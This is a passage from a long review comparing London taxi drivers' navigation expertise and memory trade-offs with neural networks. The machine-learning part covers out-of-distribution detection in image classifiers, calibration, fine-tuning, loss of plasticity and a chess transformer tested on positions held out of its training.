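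Studies of other experts make a link between chunks and hippocampal volume look unlikely. Doctors spend years learning a large body of material, so according to chunking theory they should have thousands of chunks. Woollett scanned doctors and found no difference between their hippocampi and those of people of similar age and IQ. Maguire and colleagues had earlier found no structural differences in competitors at the World Memory Championships, who can memorise many decks of cards. Woollett suggests that drivers' knowledge is unusual because its parts all connect into one coherent map, while a doctor's may be a collection of separate sets. If she is right, the growth in drivers' hippocampi reflects a large connected structure, and a large stock of separate patterns would not produce it.

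Hippocampal volume is also a poor guide to ability. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* describes two studies, one with 90 people, that found no association between hippocampal volume and navigation in the general population. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009) found that taxi drivers with more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus were better at judging distances between London landmarks. But volume was unrelated to drivers' scores on the memory tests where they did worse than other people. Finding out whether the training has a downside therefore requires looking at those tests directly.

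### A new town

Woollett and Maguire's wayfinding experiment, published in 2010, bears most closely on the blind-spot claim. Twenty drivers and 18 other men from the London area watched a film of two overlapping walks through Blackrock, a town south of Dublin that none of them knew. The film lasted just under five minutes, and they saw it four times. They then had to recognise scenes from the town, judge which of two landmarks was closer to a third, arrange photographs in the order they would pass them on a route, and draw a map.

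Drivers recognised scenes about as well as the other men, averaging 22.3 correct answers out of 32 against 22.1. They were slightly better at judging distances, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They did better on tasks that tested how the parts of the town were connected. The error score for arranging photographs was the sum of the squared distances between each photograph's place in the sequence and its correct place, so swapping two neighbouring photographs added 2. Over four routes, drivers averaged an error of 46 and the other men 70. Random guessing would average 140. Drivers also drew an average of 9.1 of the 16 road segments, against 5.4 for the other men, and their maps showed more accurately how the two walks joined up.

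This result is hard to reconcile with the popular reading. An unfamiliar town contains none of the streets that the drivers had memorised, so if their skill consisted only of stored pieces of London, it should have been useless there. Woollett and Maguire think that the drivers had learned where to direct their attention, such as to landmarks, their order and the way routes connect. That is a general method for learning places, and it still worked in the new town.

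### An altered London

In a separate session, the drivers watched two walks through an altered version of part of London. London streets made up 47% of the material. The rest came from photographs of Bath, which has buildings of similar style and age, and the walks turned off familiar streets into these new ones. The drivers again had four viewings and took the same kinds of test.

The table gives the share of each feature that people included on their maps, calculated from the published averages. The last row gives the share of available points they earned for placing landmarks correctly.

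| Map feature | Other men, Irish town | Drivers, Irish town | Drivers, familiar London streets | Drivers, new London streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road segments | 34% | 57% | 69% | 34% |
| Road junctions | 33% | 54% | 55% | 32% |
| Landmarks | 31% | 43% | 37% | 29% |
| Landmark placement | 21% | 33% | 32% | 23% |

Drivers drew much less of the new London streets than of the Irish town, although the difference in placing landmarks wasn't statistically significant. On these measures, drivers lost their advantage when the new streets were attached to London, but they still did almost exactly as well as the untrained men did in the Irish town. Long perceptual training had a similar effect in Jeter and colleagues' experiment.

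The researchers rated the maps more harshly. For orientation, the drivers' maps scored 1.65 out of 5 for the new London streets and 3.55 for the Irish town. The other men's maps of the Irish town scored 2.72. But a few new streets attached to a larger map may be harder to orient than a self-contained town, so it would be wrong to conclude that the drivers did worse on the London streets than non-drivers would have.

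Drivers had no particular trouble remembering what the new streets looked like. They recognised 68% of the new London scenes they had been shown and 61% of the scenes from the Irish town, a difference that wasn't significant. But they struggled to connect the new streets to the old ones. On average, a driver's map included only one of the three road junctions that linked the two.

The results were less dramatic when the researchers scored the altered area's old and new streets together. Drivers did significantly worse than in the Irish town on only one measure, the number of landmarks on the map. Their error in arranging photographs rose from 46 to 63, just short of significance. The researchers had too few trials to score this task for the new streets alone, so it is unknown whether drivers would have been poor at finding their way through those streets or only at drawing them.

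### Interference, or just a harder test?

Woollett and Maguire attribute the drivers' difficulty with the altered London streets to interference. When drivers try to recall a new street, they also remember the old layout, which competes with it. They had no old layout of the Irish town to cause this problem. Woollett and Maguire compare the interference to the Einstellung effect, but the comparison is imperfect because a chess player who settles for smothered mate has found a real solution, whereas the old map of London was wrong about the altered streets.

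They also offer a second possibility. The sudden changes may have made drivers abandon their overall map and rely on remembered sequences of turns, which would keep conflicting with the sequences they already knew. This would explain why the maps were so poorly joined up, but the experiment didn't test which method the drivers were using.

A simpler explanation is that the second task was harder for everyone. It had 25 road segments, compared with 16 in the Irish town, and people had to join two layouts together instead of learning just one. Only drivers took the test, so we can't separate the effect of expertise from the difficulty of the task. The Irish town was also shown on film, while London was shown as a series of still photographs, each for two seconds. Woollett and Maguire doubt that this mattered, and none of the participants mentioned it.

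A better comparison would be to have drivers learn the Bath streets as a separate town, which would show whether the streets themselves were hard to learn. One driver said after the study that the new parts would have been easier on their own. Researchers could also teach drivers and non-drivers the same small town to the same standard, then alter it for both groups. If drivers had more trouble than non-drivers, expertise would be the likely cause. If both groups struggled equally, the problem would be ordinary interference, which affects anyone updating a familiar map.

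Drivers' maps included only 55% of the junctions on streets they already knew, so a missing junction doesn't prove that a driver had forgotten it. The published map scores are also inconsistent. The averages for the old and new streets add up to 13.4 road segments, but the table for the whole map gives 8.6. The large gap between the Irish town and the new streets probably reflects a real difference, but its exact size is uncertain.

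All the participants were men, and they had only four viewings, whereas drivers at work can travel a changed route until they know it. Several compared the test to the opening of Canary Wharf, then a new business district, and said they had taken a long time to find their way around it. They eventually learned it, so their existing knowledge of London at worst slowed them down.

### Drivers knew they were struggling

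The drivers' comments are evidence against a blind spot. One said, "I couldn't link the old with the new," and others called the new parts confusing or very hard to remember. Someone with a blind spot in the strict sense would have confidently drawn a map of the wrong streets and reported no difficulty.

There is some reason to trust taxi drivers' accounts of their own thinking more than those of chess players, who said they were searching widely while their eyes stayed on the familiar solution. Spiers and Maguire (2008), in *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, had drivers navigate a detailed simulation of London and then describe what they had been thinking at each stage. Separate eye-tracking data supported the drivers' accounts.

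Even so, the drivers in the altered London described the task as a whole, after it was over. The researchers did not ask how sure they were of each street, so a driver who found the task hard could still have been certain about some roads he had drawn wrongly. A test of whether drivers notice changes would also leave out the warning about rebuilding and count how many spotted the first street that shouldn't be there.

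### Trouble with objects on a table

The 2009 study found that drivers sometimes learn less well than other people even when the material has nothing to do with London, which suggests that interference from their knowledge of London isn't their only disadvantage. Woollett and Maguire gave 20 drivers and 20 other men a large set of memory tests. In one, the men studied the positions of 16 photographs of objects on a board, then tried to put the photographs back on an empty board. They repeated this until they got every position right, and tried once more half an hour later.

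| Test | Drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to learn the 16 positions | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Positions recalled after half an hour (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Complex drawing reproduced after half an hour (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Judging distances between London landmarks (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |

Drivers were also worse at learning pairs of words. They did as well as the other men at recognising faces, words and unfamiliar buildings, and at remembering stories. With 22 memory measures, one or two differences might appear by chance, but the difference in learning object positions was too large to dismiss as chance. The bus-driver study had also found that taxi drivers were worse at learning new visual and spatial information.

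Woollett later gave a group of drivers more tests of this kind, including matching faces with names and objects with sounds. They did as well as other people on all of them. She concluded that the weakness is specific to linking objects with places.

These results complicate the claim that drivers do worse only on tasks similar to what they have learned. A board of photographs looks nothing like London, but learning it is structurally fairly close to learning a city, which largely consists of linking things to places. Learning an Irish town also involves linking things to places, yet the drivers were better at that. Woollett therefore proposes two separate problems. One is a shortage of capacity for new links between objects and places, because the map of London already uses so much of it. The other is interference when new streets resemble old ones. A real town offers many extra cues, so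 drivers' well-practised methods can make up for the shortage there, but a bare board has few cues for those methods to use.

This account fits all the results, but partly because it can use two disadvantages and a compensating skill to explain them. Woollett calls it speculative. It would be more convincing if it predicted a new result, such as drivers losing their advantage in an unfamiliar town as researchers removed landmarks.

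The study of trainees should show whether training causes the weakness, but its evidence on this is less clear than its evidence of brain growth. The groups did not differ on the memory tests at the start. After qualifying, drivers were worse than the comparison group at reproducing a complex drawing from memory. But Woollett reports in her thesis that the qualified men's scores did not change significantly from before training to after it. Drivers in the 2009 study had also reproduced the same drawing about as well as other men. Training may well cause a small weakness, but these data don't establish that it does.

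### Does the cost grow with experience?

Drivers' hippocampal volume changes with years in the job, but their problems with new learning don't appear to. In the wayfinding experiment, the drivers' experience ranged from six months to 25 years, and no measure was significantly correlated with it. The 2009 memory scores weren't either, even though the more experienced drivers in that study had a smaller anterior hippocampus. If shrinkage there caused the memory problems, the longest-serving drivers should have had the worst ones.

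The lack of a correlation is only moderate evidence against an effect of experience, because each study had 20 drivers. With that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the studies could have missed a modest effect. Every driver had completed the Knowledge before starting work. The disadvantage could arise during those few years of training and then stay the same, as Woollett and Maguire suggest for the memory tests. In that case training would create the problem, but more training would not make it worse. Some neural networks also learn new tasks poorly after long training, and an engineer can check when in training the problem appears. Doing the same for taxi drivers would require testing trainees repeatedly as they learn the Knowledge.

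A small study of retired drivers suggests that drivers' weakness in new learning may fade after they retire. Woollett compared ten retired drivers, ten working drivers of similar age, and ten retired men who had never driven taxis. Both groups of drivers had more than 30 years' experience on average. All three groups reproduced the complex drawing after a delay. Working drivers scored 15.4 out of 36, retired drivers 17.5 and the other men 21.8. The retired drivers had also lost some of their navigation skill. In a video game that reproduces central London, their routes were 10.8% longer than the ideal, compared with 5.9% for working drivers.

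We would expect this pattern if both the skill and its drawback depend on continued use. But for the drawing, the only significant difference was between working drivers and men who had never driven taxis, and those men had higher verbal IQs. The retired drivers may also be unusual. Woollett took more than two years to recruit them because most healthy drivers kept working into their seventies or eighties. She calls the results preliminary, and a proper test would follow the same drivers into retirement.

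### How drivers plan a route

Research on route planning gives a better idea of how drivers organise what they know. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025) examined how drivers plan journeys street by street in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*. The researchers gave 43 drivers a starting point and a destination, and asked them to call out every street and turn (Champalimaud Foundation, *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies*, 2025). The drivers planned 315 journeys in total. The researchers timed how long drivers thought before naming the first street and how long they paused before each later one.

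During the initial silence, drivers seemed to settle the most complex junctions first, even when these were far from the starting point. They then filled in the streets between them. The pauses didn't fit working forward from the start, one street at a time. Drivers also can't be checking every possible route, because just two options at each of 30 streets would give 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. They took longer over streets that are longer in reality, which suggests that they were picturing the physical city.

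*London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (2025) concerns a related shortcut, hierarchical planning, in which people divide a city into clusters of streets and plan at two levels. A cluster seems somewhat like a chunk, since both group many small elements into one unit. But researchers proposed hierarchical planning to explain how people cope with too many possible routes, whereas CHREST explains how they recognise patterns. The similarity doesn't test CHREST, but it is a reason to build a CHREST model of London's streets and compare its predictions with the drivers' pauses.

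If drivers do plan around a few critical junctions, that could make them either flexible or rigid. A driver who has the overall route in mind can replace one section without starting again, but a change to a critical junction might disrupt many journeys at once. Researchers could test this by closing one of those junctions, telling only half the drivers, and recording how many of the uninformed drivers still planned to drive through it.

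## Image classifiers measured at different amounts of training

Engineers can train several copies of an image classifier for different lengths of time or by different methods, then give them all the same test. Most of these tests use images from categories the classifier has no label for, and measure whether engineers can detect these images from its internal signals rather than whether its labels are correct.

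### Detectors added after training

A post-hoc detector is a formula that turns something a finished network computes into a familiarity score. The simplest one uses softmax confidence. Another, the energy score, uses the logits directly:

energy score = log(sum of e^(logit) over all labels)

Unlike softmax, this formula depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 score 2.4, while logits of 102, 101 and 100 score 102.4, although both sets give the same confidences. A third kind of detector measures how far an image's features, the values in the layer before the logits, are from those of the training images.

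Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) use invented data in *No True State-of-the-Art?* to show how much the choice of detector matters. They placed two familiar clusters of points on a plane, centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and an unfamiliar cluster at (6.5, 6.5). A simple classifier draws its boundary between the two familiar clusters. The unfamiliar points lie beyond the second cluster, much farther from the boundary, so they get higher confidence than any familiar point. AUROC was 0 for the detector based on softmax confidence and 1 for the one based on distance. In another arrangement, the unfamiliar points lay near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar ones, and AUROC was 1 for confidence and 0.325 for distance. With real images, none of the four detectors they compared was best on all 16 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar collections. A change in AUROC during training may therefore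 depend as much on the detector as on the network.

Researchers also report the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts at a particular threshold, often the one at which it accepts 95% of familiar images. Engineers call this share FPR95, but "miss rate" is plainer.

### More passes over the same images

Tajwar and colleagues trained networks on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 for 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 passes, with three networks at each length. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 photographs kept rising with longer training, but AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers seemed to drop beyond 200 passes. The drop is suggestive rather than certain, because AUROC varied much more than accuracy among the three networks at each length. House numbers are far inputs for these networks, and the experiment included no near ones.

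Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 networks as they trained. They used the energy score to detect three collections of unfamiliar images. The miss rate was good by about training pass 60, then rose. The loss on new CIFAR-10 photographs was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which performance on new images of the familiar kind gets worse. After pass 60, the network became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar images, and their scores overlapped more.

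Zhu and colleagues blame atypical training images. By pass 60, the network classified most training photographs correctly, and the ones it still got wrong tended to be odd examples of their categories. Further training forced it to fit these too, which they think spreads each category's features more widely and leaves less room between familiar and unfamiliar images. CHREST would just add a branch for an odd pattern, but fitting one odd photograph in a neural network can change its response to everything else.

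To test this explanation, the researchers made trained networks forget some of what they had learned. They masked a random share of a network's weights, which made it misclassify atypical images again, and measured its loss. They then ran training in reverse whenever the full network's loss was below that level. The average miss rate fell substantially. This fits their explanation, but reversing training could also have undone other late changes, such as the growth of the logits.

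*Average of Pruning* (2023) divides training into three stages. In the first, errors on training and test images both fall, and AUROC rises. In the second, the training error approaches zero and the test error keeps falling, but AUROC also falls. In the third, the test error levels off while AUROC fluctuates widely, so two versions of the network saved close together can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar images.

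When AUROC swings this much, some earlier version of a network will usually beat the last one by luck, so comparing the best version with the final one exaggerates the harm of long training. The same problem may affect *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), which tested generative networks, trained to model images rather than label them, at several points between the first pass and the end of training. Partly trained networks often detected unfamiliar images as well as fully trained ones, or better. The suggested reason is that networks learn colours and textures early, and these often distinguish one collection of images from another. The swings can't explain all of the apparent harm, though, because the decline in the second stage is a trend rather than a single lucky early result.

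Other experiments had the opposite result. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, trained networks to estimate the brightness of a spot in small artificial images. In a Bayesian network, each weight is a range of likely values instead of a single number. The program makes 100 predictions for each image, each with a new set of weights drawn from these ranges. If the predictions vary widely, the network is uncertain. The detector flags an image if its predictions vary more than those for 95% of familiar images, which is the same rule used to calculate the miss rate.

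Averaged over five networks, the share of unfamiliar images that this detector caught grew with the number of passes, while errors on familiar images fell. The unfamiliar images were all far inputs: either everyday photographs or familiar images with 40% of their pixels replaced by random black and white specks. In a separate test, images with only a little of a photograph blended in were harder to separate from familiar ones.

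In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) tested two detectors on two well-known networks after every training pass and found that detection improved with the quality of training. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports a similar improvement for a generative model that scores how plausible another model's scientific predictions are. The scores were a poor guide to the size of the other model's errors after 100 passes but a good one after 500, by which point the gains had levelled off.

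The stages in *Average of Pruning* may explain much of this disagreement. A network should get better at detecting unfamiliar images while it is still learning general features, and get worse only once it has fitted nearly all its training images. The brightness networks kept making fewer errors on new images as training went on, so they may never have reached that point. Bayesian training also penalises weights that move far from their starting ranges, which may prevent the unchecked weight growth that makes ordinary classifiers overconfident.

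Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 networks, including two sets whose members differ mainly in training length. One set was trained with MoCo v3, in which a network first learns from unlabelled pictures, and the other with PixMix, which blends training photographs with abstract patterns. The table gives averages over 21 detectors and eight collections of unfamiliar images.

| Method | Passes | Accuracy | AUROC | Miss rate |
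|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 100 | 69.0% | 0.841 | 50.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 300 | 72.8% | 0.853 | 50.6% |
| MoCo v3 | 1,000 | 74.6% | 0.856 | 49.8% |
| PixMix | 90 | 77.4% | 0.881 | 44.6% |
| PixMix | 180 | 78.2% | 0.873 | 46.5% |

Ten times as much training improved MoCo v3's detection slightly, while twice as much made PixMix's slightly worse. Each row has only one network, so either change could be due to chance. At this scale, repetition evidently has no large effect on detection averaged over many detectors, though it could still make a particular detector worse.

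### Changing the training method

The full study by Krumpl and colleagues mostly compares training methods. All 56 networks are ResNet-50s, a widely used design, and learned the same thousand categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Some learned from distorted or blended pictures, some first learned without labels, and some followed recipes that combine many refinements. Others had adversarial training, which uses images subtly altered to cause mistakes. None of the training aimed to improve detection of unfamiliar images. The study tested detection on two near sets of unfamiliar images, three far sets, two extreme sets and a set of synthetic images that imitate problems such as a broken camera sensor.

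The standard network classified 76.19% of familiar images correctly. Among networks at or below that accuracy, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. This correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the more accurate network always had the higher AUROC. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08. Given the number of comparisons, that is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to predict much about any one network. Across all networks, the correlation was 0.04.

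The rise comes mostly from the adversarially trained networks. The one trained against the strongest attacks had an accuracy of 54.6% and an average AUROC of 0.706, while one trained against very weak attacks had 75.7% and 0.885. The rise mainly shows that training against strong attacks lowers both a network's accuracy and its detection performance.

Higher accuracy doesn't seem to cause the fall either. A network trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of a picture, reached 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.897, among the best in the study. The most accurate network, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, reached 80.9% but had an AUROC of 0.743.

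That recipe blends images in two ways. MixUp overlays two images and mixes their labels in the same proportions, so the right label might be 60% cat and 40% dog. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. TorchVision 2 adds stronger distortions and label smoothing, which sets the target for the right label slightly below 100%. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compress a network's features. The features vary less from image to image, their values shrink, and many more of them are close to zero. Familiar images no longer produce the strong responses that had set them apart, so their scores overlap more with those of unfamiliar images.

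The next table gives the miss rates of two detectors on a far set of photographs from a nature collection. One detector uses the largest logit. The other, ReAct, caps unusually large feature values before computing its score.

| Training method | Accuracy | Miss rate, largest logit | Miss rate, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
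| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

ReAct is the better detector for the standard network but the worse one for TorchVision 2. It relies on a pattern in the features of conventionally trained networks, and the new recipes change that pattern. Azizmalayeri and colleagues instead object that capping discards information, since extreme values can reveal an unfamiliar input.

Detectors that rely on distances or on relationships between features lost less performance across the various networks. GRAM, one of these, compares statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images. Its average AUROC across the networks was only 1.7 percentage points lower than its AUROC on the standard one. Detection by softmax confidence improved steeply with accuracy among the less accurate networks. Among the more accurate ones, the decline in detection ranged from pronounced for ReAct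 to negligible for GRAM, and one detector had no decline.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34%, the pairing of network with detector 21%, the training method alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. Near images were the hardest to detect, and results for them varied relatively little between networks. Training methods made the largest difference with extreme and synthetic images, which people would most easily recognise as strange. These results give little reason to think that better training recipes create blind spots specifically for near inputs, which are poorly detected with almost any recipe.

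A detector that is good at spotting unfamiliar images may be useless at spotting mistakes on familiar ones, so a hospital that wanted warnings of both would need two signals. GRAM's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet was 0.50, no better than chance, while softmax confidence scored 0.85. But softmax confidence tends to be poor at separating unfamiliar images from hard familiar ones. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.91 when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, and 0.68 when it had misclassified them. GRAM scored 0.90 in both cases.

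### Larger and more varied training sets

More training data generally improves detection of unfamiliar inputs, though not by every measure. Ancell and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on 100 to 60,000 images. With more images, the networks detected more unfamiliar inputs at the same 5% false-alarm rate and made smaller errors on familiar ones.

Tajwar and colleagues compared classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on a tenth of it. Training on the full set raised accuracy from 82% to 96%. The table shows how well softmax confidence detected images from five unfamiliar collections. The last two columns give the share of familiar images that a user would have to reject to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

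| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, 10% of data | AUROC, all data | Familiar images rejected, 10% of data | Familiar images rejected, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs of other categories (near) | 0.778 | 0.867 | 59% | 69% |
| Celebrities' faces | 0.754 | 0.743 | 57% | 78% |
| Assorted ImageNet photographs | 0.747 | 0.900 | 65% | 54% |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 0.812 | 0.932 | 48% | 21% |
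| House numbers | 0.605 | 0.950 | 84% | 14% |

For the near images in the first row, AUROC improved considerably but false alarms increased. AUROC averages over every pair of familiar and unfamiliar images, while the threshold for catching 95% of unfamiliar images depends on the few with the highest confidence. The most confident 5% of these near images had higher confidence than 59% of familiar images after training on a tenth of the data, and higher than 69% after training on all of it. Most near images became easier to tell apart from familiar ones, but a small group became harder. A growing blind spot would produce this pattern, which AUROC alone would not show.

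A distance detector applied to the same networks did not have this problem. With the full data, the share of familiar images it had to reject fell from 71% to 40% for the near images and from 75% to 70% for faces. The networks' features had become more useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but softmax confidence did not reflect that.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of variety. The networks with less data trained for 1,000 passes instead of 200, so they saw each photograph five times as often. The extra photographs also came from the same ten categories and added less variety than the huge collections engineers now use for pretraining.

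### Calibration in 2017 and in newer networks

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is the best-known evidence that modern training makes networks overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the confidence of the networks of that time was systematically higher than their accuracy. Later studies agreed, and found that overconfidence grew as the images became less familiar.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that this description no longer fits some newer networks. They compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. The newer networks were pretrained extensively, learning from a very large dataset before training on their final task, and had stronger measures against overfitting.

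To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each network's answers into 15 equal groups by confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its average gap was only 3.8 points. The newer networks were worse calibrated because they were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 77%.

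They then tested the networks on 97 altered or harder versions of ImageNet. These kept the same categories, so accuracy could be measured too, unlike in tests with new categories. As the images grew stranger, every network's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. The older networks became more overconfident, and their calibration gaps grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points on a new collection of ordinary photographs. The newer networks had been underconfident, so their gaps on the same collection shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points. On a much harder collection, the newer networks' gaps stayed about the same while the older networks' gaps grew sharply.

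Correcting the underconfidence can remove this protection. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant chosen to match confidence to accuracy on familiar images. For ConvNeXt, it reduced the gap on ImageNet from 9.4 points to 1.6. But for EVA on heavily corrupted images, every correction Hekler and colleagues tried worsened calibration. With temperature scaling, the gap grew by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and 3.4 at the highest. Tuning confidence only on familiar images may therefore cause more silent failures on unfamiliar ones.

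These findings count against the idea that more training simply means more overconfidence. They don't show that pretraining fixed the overconfidence, because the newer networks differ from the older ones in design, training data and training method. The newer networks' advantage also didn't extend to four collections of medical images. After further training on these, convolutional networks (which process an image through small local filters) were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

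### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Engineers usually adapt a pretrained network by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. This may be the closest networks come to the popular picture of expertise, in which a broadly capable learner becomes narrower by specialising.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared adjusting every layer of pretrained image networks with training only a new last layer. On average, adjusting every layer gave higher accuracy on familiar images but lower accuracy on altered ones. They attribute the lower accuracy to the new last layer, which starts with random weights. While that layer is still poor, training also changes the earlier layers to compensate. This changes the features of images like those in the new training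 set much more than the features of other images, so the last layer ends up suited only to the changed features. Training the last layer first and then the whole network avoided much of the damage.

Here the specialised network did worse on unfamiliar images than a less thoroughly adapted one, as the blind-spot claim predicts. But the study compared two methods of adapting a network, so it doesn't show that performance on these images worsens with each further pass over the training data.

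*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) measures the effect of longer fine-tuning on pretrained text classifiers, using versions of each classifier saved at intervals between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. Longer fine-tuning made unfamiliar texts harder to detect for almost every combination of classifier and detector. It also raised the miss rate more than it lowered AUROC, so AUROC alone would understate the harm.

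### Silent failures at a fixed confidence

Like AUROC, the miss rate doesn't count silent failures, because researchers set a new threshold for each network based on its scores for familiar images. But a user who trusts every answer above 90% confidence keeps the same threshold after engineers retrain the network.

TorchVision 2 had the lowest AUROC among the high-accuracy recipes that Krumpl and colleagues tested, which makes it look like a strong case of training that creates blind spots, yet it may produce few silent failures at a 90% confidence threshold. Its average calibration gap was 41 percentage points. The network was right 81% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 19 of those points, even if it had been completely certain of every answer. Most of the gap must be underconfidence, so probably few of its answers, right or wrong, reach the threshold. A user would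 instead have to double-check many correct answers.

Longer training on the same images can reverse the direction of the error. The CIFAR-10 networks that Zhu and colleagues followed became more confident about unfamiliar images after pass 60, as expected from the growth of their weights and logits. Every label for those images was wrong, so higher confidence should put more wrong labels above any fixed confidence threshold. This is good evidence that repetition can make silent failures more common in ordinary classifiers, though a direct count of wrong labels above a fixed threshold would be better. The networks were still improving on new images of the familiar kind, so an engineer who monitored only accuracy and loss on those images would see no warning.

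### Learning new tasks after long training

Long training can also make a network worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling one pair of ImageNet categories apart, then another. Networks started each task with their weights from the previous one. Those with standard training learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than very simple networks. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do old tasks.

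Networks kept their plasticity when the training method continually added some randomness. The researchers' own method regularly resets a small share of the least useful units to new random weights. The benefit of added randomness suggests that long training leaves a network with too little variety among its units to build new features.

A network that has lost plasticity learns even unrelated tasks poorly. London's taxi drivers also had trouble learning, but mainly when new streets connected to ones they already knew. Their trouble learning where objects belonged on a table is somewhat closer to a loss of plasticity, though it did not measurably increase with experience. CHREST predicts no loss of plasticity, because adding a branch takes the same simulated time however many nodes the program already has.

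Loss of plasticity can make a classifier's blind spots harder to correct once someone has found them. A network that has already been through a long series of updates on new examples may learn the next correction poorly, and retraining from fresh weights could work better. Loss of plasticity doesn't make a finished classifier more likely to mislabel an unfamiliar image.

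## Chess and Go networks in positions they were not trained on

Researchers can give a grandmaster and a neural network the same chess position and use a stronger program to evaluate both moves. Few other fields allow such a close comparison between human and machine expertise. Most studies test only humans or only machines, but we can at least compare their results.

### A chess model with some positions removed

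Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. They used about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with Stockfish's preferred move. The network is a transformer, the design that language models use, with about 270 million adjustable weights. It reads a position as a line of text, gives every possible move a probability and plays the likeliest one. It doesn't look ahead, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

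Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece. In these positions, one side had either more pieces of one kind than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers therefore knew exactly which positions the model had not been trained on, which nobody can know about a human player.

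They then tested the model on eight sets of about 1,000 boards each. The puzzles are positions where usually only one move works.

| Test set | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
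| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts (back row shuffled, with some restrictions) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Starts with the back row in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model had learned the rules well enough to follow them on boards it had never seen. On the removed puzzles it made only four illegal moves, all of which exposed its own king by moving a pinned piece. Even on boards crowded with knights and rooks, nine in ten of its moves were legal.

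Removing the puzzle positions from training barely affected the quality of the model's moves either. It matched Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on familiar puzzles, and played the whole solution correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8%. A third queen moves like the first, so the model could apply what it knew about one queen to three. But these puzzles are easier near inputs than the ones in the experiments on human experts, where moving a single knight reversed the right answer, because nobody chose the extra pieces to make a familiar move fail.

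The fall to about 30% on game positions is harder to interpret. A player with three queens can often win in many ways, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may be just as good. The same is true of the last row, where White may have dozens of legal moves and an overwhelming advantage. A 2% match might be no better than choosing at random, yet many of the other moves could still win. Measuring how much each move worsened the position would distinguish mistakes from good alternatives, but Mészáros and colleagues measured only agreement with Stockfish.

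They explain the low Chess960 score in a similar way. Only pawns and knights can move at the start of a game, which gives a player at most 20 legal moves. The model and Stockfish both rarely move a pawn just one square, which leaves about 12 moves. Several of these are good, so Stockfish's first choice is partly arbitrary. A random choice from the 12 would match it about 8% of the time and would be in Stockfish's top ten up to 83% of the time. The model's 22.7% match rate is therefore well above chance, but its 88.8% top-ten rate is not far above what random choice could achieve.

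The model's opening moves show some rigidity. It moved a pawn from d2 to d4 or from c2 to c4 in 695 of the 959 Chess960 positions (72%), while Stockfish chose those moves in only 28%. The model may have been defaulting to the moves that are best on average, like the networks that Kang and colleagues studied. Those moves may still have been good, so it is unclear whether the rigidity hurt its play.

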